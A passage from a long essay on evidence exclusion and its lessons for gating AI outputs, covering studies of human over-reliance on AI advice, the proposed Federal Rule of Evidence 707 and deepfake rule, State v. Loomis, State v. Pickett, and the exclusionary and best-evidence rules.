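| Effort the analysis takes | Juror who chooses in advance | Juror who can decide after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Rises from 0% to 10% | Rises from 0% to 10% |
| 30 to 37.5 | Falls from 30% to 10% | Rises from 0% to 10% |
| 37.5 to 40 | Falls from 30% to 10% | Falls from 30% to 10% |
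| Above 40 | Rises from 30% to 50% | Rises from 30% to 50% |

For a juror who can decide as she goes, exclusion helps only if her cost of effort falls in the narrow range between 37.5 and 40. A judge would need to know that cost very precisely to tell whether exclusion would help.

### A model's summary and the work behind it

Someone who asks an AI model to analyse data has a similar choice. The model's summary may take a minute to read, while the code and calculations behind it take an hour to inspect. A developer could hide the summary, hoping the user will inspect the work instead, but the user may approve the work without looking at it. Users also normally read a summary before deciding whether to look further, and exclusion rarely helps a juror who approaches evidence in this way.

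Whether the developer should interfere depends on who suffers from a mistake. A person choosing a restaurant does the checking herself and has to eat the meal if it's bad, so she can decide how much checking is worthwhile. An engineer who approves software that thousands of people rely on is closer to the juror, because most of the harm from a careless decision would fall on other people.

The juror would study both items if the analysis took less than 30 units of effort, or if her stake in a correct verdict rose from 100 to more than about 117. Either change would reduce the risk of error to zero, while exclusion only reduces it to 10%. Researchers have tried all three approaches with people who use AI advice.

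### Making people wait or think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or make their own choice before seeing them. Researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

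| Share who identified the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Wait, click or choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles helped considerably when the AI was wrong, although people still did worse than those who had no AI. Overall, the obstacles made no significant difference. Only a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so even a large improvement on those questions had little effect on the total, and participants may also have used the correct suggestions less.

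Participants found the designs with obstacles more complex. Across all designs, people who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer who picks the design users say they prefer could therefore pick the one that protects them least.

More recently, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between effectiveness and preference among 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance (accepting the AI's output when it is wrong) the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful.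 Asking both kinds of questions seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm.

A delay that does not lead people to think about the question just wastes their time. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) finds no detectable sign that users thought better of chatbot answers that took longer to appear, and finds that long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions.

### Making checking cheaper

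Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check an AI more when checking takes less effort. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could spot the mistake by following the path.

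The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In a small maze, people can easily find the exit themselves, so the path saves them little effort. In a large one, checking the path is far easier than solving the maze. Further studies found less over-reliance when the explanation was easier to follow and when participants earned more for correct answers. These results fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

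An explanation from a real AI model may not expose the model's mistakes so clearly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models made people follow the AI more often, largely when it was wrong, and did not improve their accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, apparently without giving them an easy way to spot errors.

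The effort it takes to reject an answer matters too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A company that asks reviewers to fix every mistake they find may therefore get fewer reports of mistakes.

Raising the reader's stake has a more limited effect. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, these figures were 39% and 7%. Across several experiments, money improved accuracy when AI advice was available, because people overrode the advice more often, but they still seldom admitted that they did not know. The result is also relevant to hiding the AI's answers,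 because without them many people gave no answer, which is safer than a confident mistake if someone else can take over the question.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is the closest test of the theory. Participants judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of its output.

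The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% for a person working alone. Hiding its verdict on every sentence could therefore have thrown away good information, as excluding a very strong statement would in the car example. Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, while unassisted people were right about 69.3%.

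On these sentences, people who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. When the hidden verdict was correct, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% for people without help. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people without help.

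Withholding the verdict prevented over-reliance, as the theory predicts. But the quotations also made checking easier, which may explain much of the improvement. Search results alone did not help, although they too came without a verdict. A developer who hid the verdict and left people to search raw sources might therefore gain very little.

Jain and colleagues then used the fact-checker's verdicts on most sentences and a majority vote of people on the difficult ones. This combination was 91.3% accurate when people saw the quotations and 89.3% when they had no help. Some of that difference may come from practice, because the assisted votes came from a later round. In a still later round, unassisted people had improved enough to raise the combination's accuracy to 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing practised raters the fact-checker's full output, with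 verdicts and confidence levels, now made them less accurate than working alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also looks at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it had got wrong. People who worked through parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

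Withholding a recommendation can also make decisions much slower. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares an AI that recommends an answer with one that helps people evaluate hypotheses. People took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with the hypotheses and 28.9 seconds with the recommendation, and accuracy did not differ significantly. However, the recommendation made people more inclined to answer yes than they were without AI, while the hypotheses did not significantly change this tendency. The extra 20 seconds may be worthwhile if a false yes is especially harmful, but not if only overall accuracy matters.

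### Delaying a conclusion instead of suppressing it

A developer can delay a conclusion instead of suppressing it, so that the reader can still use it. In the car example, suppose the judge let the juror see the statement only after she had studied the analysis. The analysis would settle the question 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, she would spend 5 more units of effort on the statement, which would remove the remaining doubt. Her expected effort would be 35 + 0.6 × 5 = 38, less than the loss of 50 from guessing. The risk of error would be zero, compared with 10% if the judge suppressed the statement.

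The delay would also make her more willing to study the analysis. She would study it if it took up to 47 units of effort. Without the statement, her limit would be 40, because the analysis alone would still leave her with some risk of error.

A fixed waiting period does not have this effect, because the juror could ignore the analysis until the statement is released. The release has to depend on her working through the analysis, which is hard to verify. Software can require a user to record an answer before it shows the model's conclusion, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, but a user in a hurry can enter a guess. A question about a specific detail of the underlying work would be harder to answer without looking at that work, but answering would take more time, and someone would have to write the question.

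## Fairness and the chance to challenge machine evidence

A jury could weigh all the evidence correctly and still treat a defendant unfairly if he had no chance to answer it. For this reason, courts exclude some evidence that may well be true, to protect the person it would hurt. This protection is harder to provide when the evidence comes from a machine, because a lawyer cannot question a program as she would a witness.

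### Hearsay and cross-examination

The neighbour who said that the defendant's car was outside the bank may have seen a different car, remembered the wrong day or lied. If she testifies, the defendant's lawyer can ask how far away she was standing and whether she has a grudge against the defendant. If a friend of hers repeats the remark instead, the lawyer can establish only that the friend heard it. Jurors seem to give hearsay little weight, so the defendant's lost chance to question the neighbour is a better justification for the rule against hearsay than the fear that jurors will be fooled.

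Cross-examination can expose mistakes, so it serves accuracy. It also gives the defendant a part in the proceeding that decides his future, which may matter to him even if the witness doesn't change her story. American law does not always require cross-examination. For example, an exception to the hearsay rule admits a company's routine records, on the theory that the company has its own reasons to keep them accurate.

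Most machine output falls outside the hearsay rule, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person says, writes or does. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court held that if the program had placed the marker automatically, no person had made a statement, so there was no hearsay. It said doubts about the program's accuracy belong under the authentication rules, which require proof that an item is what the party offering it claims.

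This works well enough for a map, because anyone can check where a set of coordinates lies, but less well for a conclusion. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Under the hearsay exceptions, a bank's routine automated log would then have a much better chance of admission than a chatbot's answer to an officer's one-off question.

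Furman, reporting for the federal evidence committee, doubts that the hearsay rule fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal does not depend on cross-examination. Courts already use the hearsay exceptions to decide which statements they can accept without questioning the person who made them, and he wants courts to make the same decision about statements by machines.

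### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution gives defendants in criminal cases a right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court held in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) that prosecutors may not use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to help prove a case, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine her. This rule applies even if a judge finds the statement reliable. The Court compared skipping confrontation because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping a jury trial because the defendant is obviously guilty.

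No reliability gate, however good, can therefore satisfy this right. A defendant may insist on questioning a laboratory analyst even if the analyst is right 99.9% of the time. Only the accused has the right, so prosecutors cannot use it to keep out evidence that helps the defence.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an analyst who had tested suspected drugs did not testify. The prosecution instead called a colleague who had taken no part in the tests, and he went through the analyst's records in giving his opinion. The Court held that telling the jury what such records say, as the basis for an expert's opinion, can violate the right to confrontation. Lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may rely on such records without disclosing them to the jury. According to Furman, most appear to think an expert may not.

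An expert who passes on a model's conclusion is in a similar position to someone who presents a colleague's analysis, since neither can explain what happened in it. But courts have generally declined to treat software as a witness. A defendant may be able to question the technician who ran the program and learn only that she ran it.

### Judging a person by a group

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1% chance he did not pay, and to rule for the organiser, a civil court needs only to find this more likely than not. Yet most people think the spectator should win. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised this example in 1977, and legal theorists still disagree about why the organiser's evidence is inadequate.

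One explanation is that the attendance figures would be almost the same whether or not this man had paid. An eyewitness who says she saw him climb the fence could also be wrong, but she would probably have said something else if he had bought a ticket. He can also question her about what she saw, whereas he has no similar way to challenge the figures because they do not concern anything he did.

Frederick Schauer replies that every judgment about an individual rests on generalisations. We believe an eyewitness who had a clear view because people with a clear view are usually right, which is also a generalisation about a group. If Schauer is correct, a ban on group data would leave courts with no evidence. But a person can reasonably demand a chance to show that he does not belong to the group, that the figures for the group are wrong, or that something about his case makes them a poor guide.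 *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, shows how hard such a challenge can be when a program produces the figure.

### What Eric Loomis could check

In 2013, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The presentence report given to the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and answers to an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by supervision. The program's maker treated its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret.

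Loomis argued that this secrecy kept him from testing whether the scores were accurate, and that he had a right to a sentence based on his own conduct instead of a group's. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2016. It said that he could check whether his record and answers were correct, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. Judges could keep using the scores, but not as the deciding factor. The court also required future reports to warn judges, for example, that the method was secret, that the scores described groups, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it overrated the risk from minority offenders.

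Because Loomis could see the inputs, he could have pointed out if the program had counted another man's arrest. But he could not learn how much each arrest or answer had raised his score, so he could not argue that the program gave too much weight to something irrelevant in his case. The warnings did not solve this problem, because a judge who knows only that some people's scores may be too high cannot tell whose scores to correct or by how much.

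The scores also did not have to pass a reliability test first, because the ordinary rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing, so Loomis had to rely on the Constitution's broader guarantee of due process. Many AI systems that rate people for jobs, loans or housing are even further removed from courtroom rules, and the people they rate may never learn that a score exists.

### Access to a program's code

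Corey Pickett, a defendant in New Jersey, got more access to the software used in his case than Loomis did. Prosecutors wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code so that their own expert could look for errors. The developer, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection under strict conditions, including possible liability of $1 million for a breach, and argued that studies had already validated the program.

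In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court required the prosecution to provide the code, under an order protecting the company's secrets, before the trial judge decided whether the results were reliable enough to admit. The court reasoned that a sound statistical method does not guarantee a sound program, because programmers make mistakes when they turn a method into code. Rule 702 makes the same distinction between an expert's method and its application.

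In an earlier case, from 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni, now a member of the federal evidence committee, ordered New York City's laboratory to give a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways its users might not have known about. The defence had not learned of this from validation studies. However, a defect in the code does not by itself show that the result in a particular case was wrong.

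Source code would help much less with a language model. The code that runs such a model is fairly short, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as instructions. Someone contesting its conclusion would learn more by running the model again with one fact changed. Loomis, for example, could have changed one interview answer and seen whether he was still rated high risk. He would also have needed test results for people like him, and someone required to answer questions about the rerun and those results.

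### The gap that Rule 707 addressed

The federal evidence committee began studying AI in 2023 and found a gap in its rules. An expert who relies on AI must pass the reliability test in Rule 702. A memorandum prepared for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives examples of experts who could not. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state case about a family trust, an expert who had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot could not recall what he had asked it, what sources it had used or how it worked. The court tried the same prompt in Copilot several times, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

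In a federal patent case, *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, an expert used commercial software to score how important each patent was but could not explain how one program calculated its scores. The judge excluded the testimony. Courts have been more lenient when AI plays a smaller part. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, an engineer used ChatGPT to confirm his opinion after finishing his report, and the judge admitted the opinion because it rested on his own experience and analysis.

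The difficulty arises when a party offers the output without an expert. A technician can testify that she ran a face through a recognition program and got a match. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can establish that a computer produced the output, so the party may not even need the technician. Neither route clearly triggers the reliability test in Rule 702, so a party whose expert would fail that test could have a better chance of getting the output admitted by not calling the expert.

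### The 2025 draft

The committee considered changing Rule 702 but decided against it because it had amended the rule in 2023 and a passage on machines would fit poorly in a rule about experts in general. Instead, it drafted a new two-sentence Rule 707. The draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion from a human witness would have been subject to that rule. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", and the committee's explanatory note gave a mercury thermometer and an electronic scale as examples.

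The committee was unsure about its own draft. Furman reported in May 2025 that the committee recommended publishing the rule for comment. A month later, he told the committee that oversees all the federal rules, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved". Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* adds that some members of his committee did not necessarily support the version they had voted to publish, but wanted to hear what others thought.

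By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee also held two public hearings. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) describes the lawyers at the first as sceptical.

Many critics thought Rule 707 was premature. One witness had searched the case law as of January 2026 and found no example of a party offering a generative AI model's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The Justice Department also considered the problem hypothetical. It preferred to have no such rule, and argued that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to manage trials.

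Federal public defenders, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed. The defenders said that such evidence was already appearing in their cases. They gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool investigators use to copy the contents of a phone. They argued that a plain copy may need no expert, but that another program that searches the copy for patterns and infers who knows whom is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that a judge could now admit such an inference through a lay witness without scrutiny under Rule 702.

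These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and judges often admit evidence without a written opinion, so a search of published decisions can miss much of what happens in court. In addition, the witness searched for generative AI, while the proposed rule also covered older kinds of software, including facial recognition.

Other critics feared that the rule might encourage lawyers to offer machine evidence without an expert, because it described how to do so. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from a group that litigates for free-market causes, approves of the rule's goals but predicts that its text would bring more unreliable evidence into trials. The committee had tried to prevent this by warning in its note that a party would find the requirements difficult, and sometimes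 impossible, to meet without an expert, but a note carries less authority than the text of a rule.

Some commenters wanted AI-specific standards instead of Rule 702's. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, rejected this because the same program would then face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. Parties could again choose the easier test, which was the problem the proposed rule was meant to solve.

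### The 2026 redraft

Capra prepared three new versions for the committee's meeting on May 7, 2026. One required an expert to prove to the judge that the AI was reliable. Another also required an expert to testify at trial, where the other side could cross-examine her. The members preferred the third, which ordinarily required an expert to establish reliability but let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

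| | 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the text covers | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | Products of "artificial intelligence" offered without an expert |
| What the text exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that courts accept them without proof |
| Need for an expert | None stated, though the note calls it difficult to do without one | An expert ordinarily has to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
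| Notice to the other side | None stated | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond |
| Definition of the technology | None | The definition in a 2020 federal statute on AI |

The accompanying note also changed in a way that would have helped Loomis, by adding questions about what the opposing party can find out. Under the 2025 note, judges would consider whether the training data suited the people involved in the case and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. Under the new note, they would also ask what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. They would ask whether those evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, and whether the opposing party knows as much about its workings as it would about a human expert's reasoning.

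Under the redraft, an expert can still satisfy the judge before trial and never appear in front of the jury, which then receives a machine's conclusion without a witness who can answer questions about it. The note acknowledges this problem and suggests that the opposing party bring its own expert or show that the system has produced inconsistent results, and that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. All of this takes the opposing party time and money, and that party has to find its own witness instead of questioning the other side's.

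In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, an American group that campaigns on court rules, asks whether anyone can meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert witness. Capra's strictest version of Rule 707 would have required an expert in every case. But Rule 702 already covers cases with experts, so Rule 707 would have added little.

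### The October symposium and the position in November

The changes were large enough that the committee would have had to publish the rule for comment again, which it decided not to do yet. The members agreed unanimously to discuss the redraft in the autumn with AI specialists and practising lawyers, who could advise on the definition and on whether courts needed the rule. The meeting was set for October 15 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, a summary of the official notice.

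Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The gap that the committee identified in 2023 therefore remains. Federal judges can still exclude doubtful output under general rules such as Rule 403, but no federal rule of evidence specifically requires them to test it for reliability when there is no expert witness.

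Ontario has moved further, with draft rules that would let a court require the party offering AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, its inputs and the prompts (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the rules, explains that prompts matter because someone who asks an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of his peers will get a different answer from someone who asks about his lack of productivity. Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the rules would not force anyone to disclose them, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence if a party kept them secret.

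A UK judge has told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The instruction follows a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council. It addresses a different part of the problem from Rule 707, because the other side can already question an expert.

### Why deepfakes need a different rule

The American committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or documents fabricated with AI. Rule 707 covers disputes about whether output that everyone agrees came from a machine is correct, whereas the dispute over a deepfake is about whether the item is genuine. Testing the reliability of a video generator would not settle that, because a perfectly reliable generator could still produce a false recording of a robbery.

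Courts currently require little proof that evidence is authentic. A witness's statement that she recognises the people in a video is usually enough to let the jury decide whether the video is real. Under draft Rule 901(c), the party challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

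The committee has held this rule back too. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who responded had encountered a dispute over a deepfake. A bare accusation would not trigger the procedure, because otherwise any party could force its opponent to prove that every photograph was real. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department raised the opposite worry, that people who cannot detect a good deepfake may never be able to produce the evidence needed to challenge it. Capra replied that they could point to other clues, such as the device on which a file originated. Under Ontario's draft rules, AI-generated material is presumed inadmissible once a court finds that a party failed to disclose its origin.

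### Defining what a gate covers

Anyone who builds a gate for AI claims faces the problems that held up Rule 707. Its 2025 wording covered too much, because machines also generate emails, faxes and copies of phone records. The 2026 definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This is narrower, but it arguably still includes a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's sales. The Justice Department also objected that many everyday tools combine AI with other technology, so a court would have to decide how much AI is enough for the rule to apply.

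Another part of the rule avoids much of this difficulty, because both drafts apply only to conclusions that would count as expert testimony if a person gave them. The test depends on the kind of claim rather than the machine that produced it, so a copy of a phone's contents is treated differently from a program's guess about who the owner's accomplices are. A developer could do the same by checking every inference about a person's character or future, whether it came from a language model or a simple formula, and letting plain copies of records through. A copy may still be wrong, but the person can compare it with the original.

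### Can test results replace an explanation?

Both drafts allow evidence from a system that nobody can fully explain, if tests establish a low error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) already contained this exception, and the 2026 note adds that an expert should ordinarily provide the proof. Scholars quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules memorandum disagree about whether such testing is enough. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney favour testing. They borrow a question from two AI textbook authors, who ask whether you would rather board a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has no explanation but has completed 100 safe flights.

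Jurs and DeVito, who also studied the effects of *Daubert*, want judges to be able to trace how a system reached its conclusion. They describe an image program that identified horse pictures by a copyright tag that appeared only on them, and another that told huskies from wolves by checking for snow in the background.

These programs would have done very well on test pictures with the same tags and snow. A test therefore supports a conclusion only if the test cases resemble the new case, as the committee's note recognises. It can be hard to know which similarities matter without some idea of how the program works. The aircraft's 100 flights are good evidence because the next flight will be much like them.

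An error rate can also mislead when a program searches many people. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches an innocent person once in 100,000 comparisons, and the police search a million photographs. They should expect about 10 false matches. Even if the program also finds the culprit, each person it flags has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit, based on the match alone. A defendant can make this argument only if he knows how many photographs the police searched. Test results can replace a full explanation of the program, but he still needs to know how the police used it.

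### Writing a rule for technology that keeps changing

Furman noted in May 2026 that a rule published that summer could not take effect until December 1, 2028. The postponement adds at least another year. By then, a definition from a 2020 statute may fit the technology badly. A requirement for experts may also be out of date if, as some commenters expect, AI systems can demonstrate their own reliability. The redraft allows for this by letting judges accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. For deepfakes, the committee planned to keep a finished rule in reserve and adopt it when courts needed it. That would save drafting time but not the years of comment and approval that follow.

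Because a developer can change a gate in an afternoon, two people with identical records may unfairly get different results if a threshold changes between their applications. The person who loses cannot contest the decision unless the developer has recorded which versions of the model and gate produced it.

### A claim about a person and a claim about a theorem

Suppose a landlord asks an AI model to summarise a tenant's application. The model finds a court record and writes that a previous landlord evicted her in 2022, but that the record may belong to someone else with the same name. A gate checks both claims against the available documents. It passes the eviction claim because the eviction appears in the court record, and withholds the caveat because nothing in the documents supports it. The landlord reads about the eviction and rents to someone else.

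The gate has worked as designed, but withholding a claim has made the result less fair. The applicant could have corrected the mistake by giving her date of birth, but nobody asked her for it. A stricter gate that withheld both claims would have protected her this time, but she still would not have been told about the record, which the next landlord's system may handle differently.

A mistaken proof is easier to correct than a false claim about a person. The written argument contains nearly everything a reader needs to find the error, and any competent mathematician can look for it. When OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a wrong sign, the correction did not depend on one particular person learning that they existed. A claim about a person often depends on facts that only she knows or has a reason to look up, and she bears most of the harm if it is false. Asking her about the claim therefore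 improves accuracy and treats her fairly.

### What a fair gate would provide

The applicant would first need to see the sources themselves. The court record would show the wrong date of birth, while a citation to "court records" would not help her much. She may also need to see the landlord's question, for the reason Lauwers gives. A landlord who asked for reasons to reject her would probably have received a more negative summary than one who asked for a neutral account.

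The applicant would also need to know that the gate had withheld a claim. In court, the lawyers on both sides know what the judge has excluded, but the jury does not. A developer could keep a withheld claim off the landlord's screen but show it to the applicant, with the reason for the decision. She would then learn that the model had identified a possible namesake. Whether to tell the landlord that a claim was withheld is a separate choice, because readers may react to the omission itself.

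Finally, she would need someone other than the original checker to reconsider the decision, with the power to change it, because the same program would give her the same answer. A developer with millions of users cannot hold a hearing on every sentence, and a restaurant recommendation does not need one. The draft deepfake rule suggests a way to limit the work. A person who contests a claim would have to give a specific reason to think it wrong, and the organisation relying on the claim would then have to show that it is probably right. The applicant could easily give such a reason by pointing to her date of birth, but only if someone had already shown her the record.

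## Exclusion to change behaviour or protect other interests

When police search a house illegally and find heroin, nobody doubts that it is heroin, and a jury that saw it would probably reach a more accurate verdict. American courts often exclude it anyway, to give the police a reason to obey the law next time. A rule like this is meant to change how people outside the courtroom behave, so it works only if they respond to it.

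Exclusion changes behaviour only if the people who produce the evidence expect a court to exclude it if they break the rule, and care about losing it. They must also have no easier way to get it admitted than following the rule. For example, a police officer who can lie about how he found drugs has little reason to apply for a warrant.

### Illegally obtained evidence

The Supreme Court adopted this exclusionary rule for federal cases in 1914 and extended it to state courts in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). It now justifies the rule mainly as a deterrent and makes exceptions where it expects exclusion to deter nobody. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police had reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued. The Court let the prosecution use the evidence because the mistake was the judge's.

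The police lose more from exclusion when they could have searched legally. An officer who could have got a warrant loses a likely conviction by searching without one. But if his suspicions were too weak for a warrant, he had no case to lose, and an illegal search at least lets him seize any drugs he finds.

Officers who know the rule may also plan around it. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), tax investigators arranged for someone to take a banker's briefcase and photograph the papers inside, then used the papers against one of the bank's customers. The Supreme Court allowed this because the briefcase did not belong to the customer, and only someone whose own rights were violated by the search can ask a court to exclude the evidence.

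It is hard to measure whether the rule deters illegal searches, because a search that finds nothing rarely leads to a trial and so leaves little record. *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (Oaks, 1970) concluded that the available data neither established nor refuted a deterrent effect. For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, Orfield (1987) interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers, who said they learned from having evidence excluded and sought warrants more often. This is direct evidence that officers responded to the rule, but it comes from a small group describing their own conduct.

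*Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates* (Atkins and Rubin, 2003) compared states that had to adopt the exclusionary rule after *Mapp* with states that already had it. It estimated that adoption raised burglary by 6.3% and robbery by 7.7%. If the estimates are right, the rule changed policing, but they don't show whether officers gave up illegal searches, legal ones or both.

The evidence of substitution is more troubling. Before *Mapp*, New York officers often testified that they had searched a suspect and found drugs on him. Afterwards, many more testified that the suspect had dropped the drugs as they approached, which made a search unnecessary. Lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony. Some suspects do drop drugs, but they had no obvious reason to start doing so more often in 1961.

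*Testilying* (Slobogin, 1996) cites a survey in which judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers estimated that police lie in 20% to 50% of hearings on whether to exclude such evidence. These are opinions, and the true rate may be lower. But if police lie even occasionally, counting successful challenges will overstate how far they comply with the law.

### Making parties bring the best evidence

Dale Nance, an American evidence scholar, argues in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that many exclusionary rules make more sense as controls on lawyers than as protection for jurors. Lawyers choose what to present, and they often prefer evidence that is hard to challenge or cheap. On this view, a court excludes inferior evidence to make lawyers bring the best reasonably available.

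Suppose a supplier is suing a customer for $20,000 and has to prove that a delivery arrived. The supplier's office manager can testify that the driver told her it arrived. Finding the driver and bringing him to court would cost $2,000. The supplier has a 60% chance of winning with the manager's account, 65% with the driver's testimony and 40% with neither.

If the court admits the manager's account, the driver adds only 5 percentage points, worth $1,000, so the supplier doesn't bring him. If the court excludes it, the driver adds 25 points, worth $5,000, and the supplier pays to bring him. The customer's lawyer can then question the driver, who made the delivery.

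The rule backfires if finding the driver costs $6,000, because the supplier will then bring nobody and the jury will know less than it would without the rule. It also fails if the manager can get away with claiming that she saw the delivery herself, and it can't work if the driver has died. The federal rules make some exceptions for evidence that can't be produced. For example, they generally require the original to prove what a document says, but accept other proof if the original is lost, unless the party offering that proof destroyed it in bad faith.

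A gate on AI claims could follow the same principle by rejecting a model's description of a court decision unless it comes with the relevant passage. This would make sense when the system can retrieve the decision, but otherwise it would lose information without any benefit. The developer would also have to check that the passage supports the description, because attaching a genuine but irrelevant passage is easier than finding the right one.

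### Character evidence and the reward for obeying the law

Courts usually say they limit evidence of a defendant's past crimes because jurors may misuse it. Lester and colleagues summarise a different explanation, which the law professor Chris Sanchirico proposed in 2001. The law discourages crime by making punishment depend on what a person does. His past is already fixed when he decides whether to commit the next crime, so basing punishment on it gives him no reason to choose differently.

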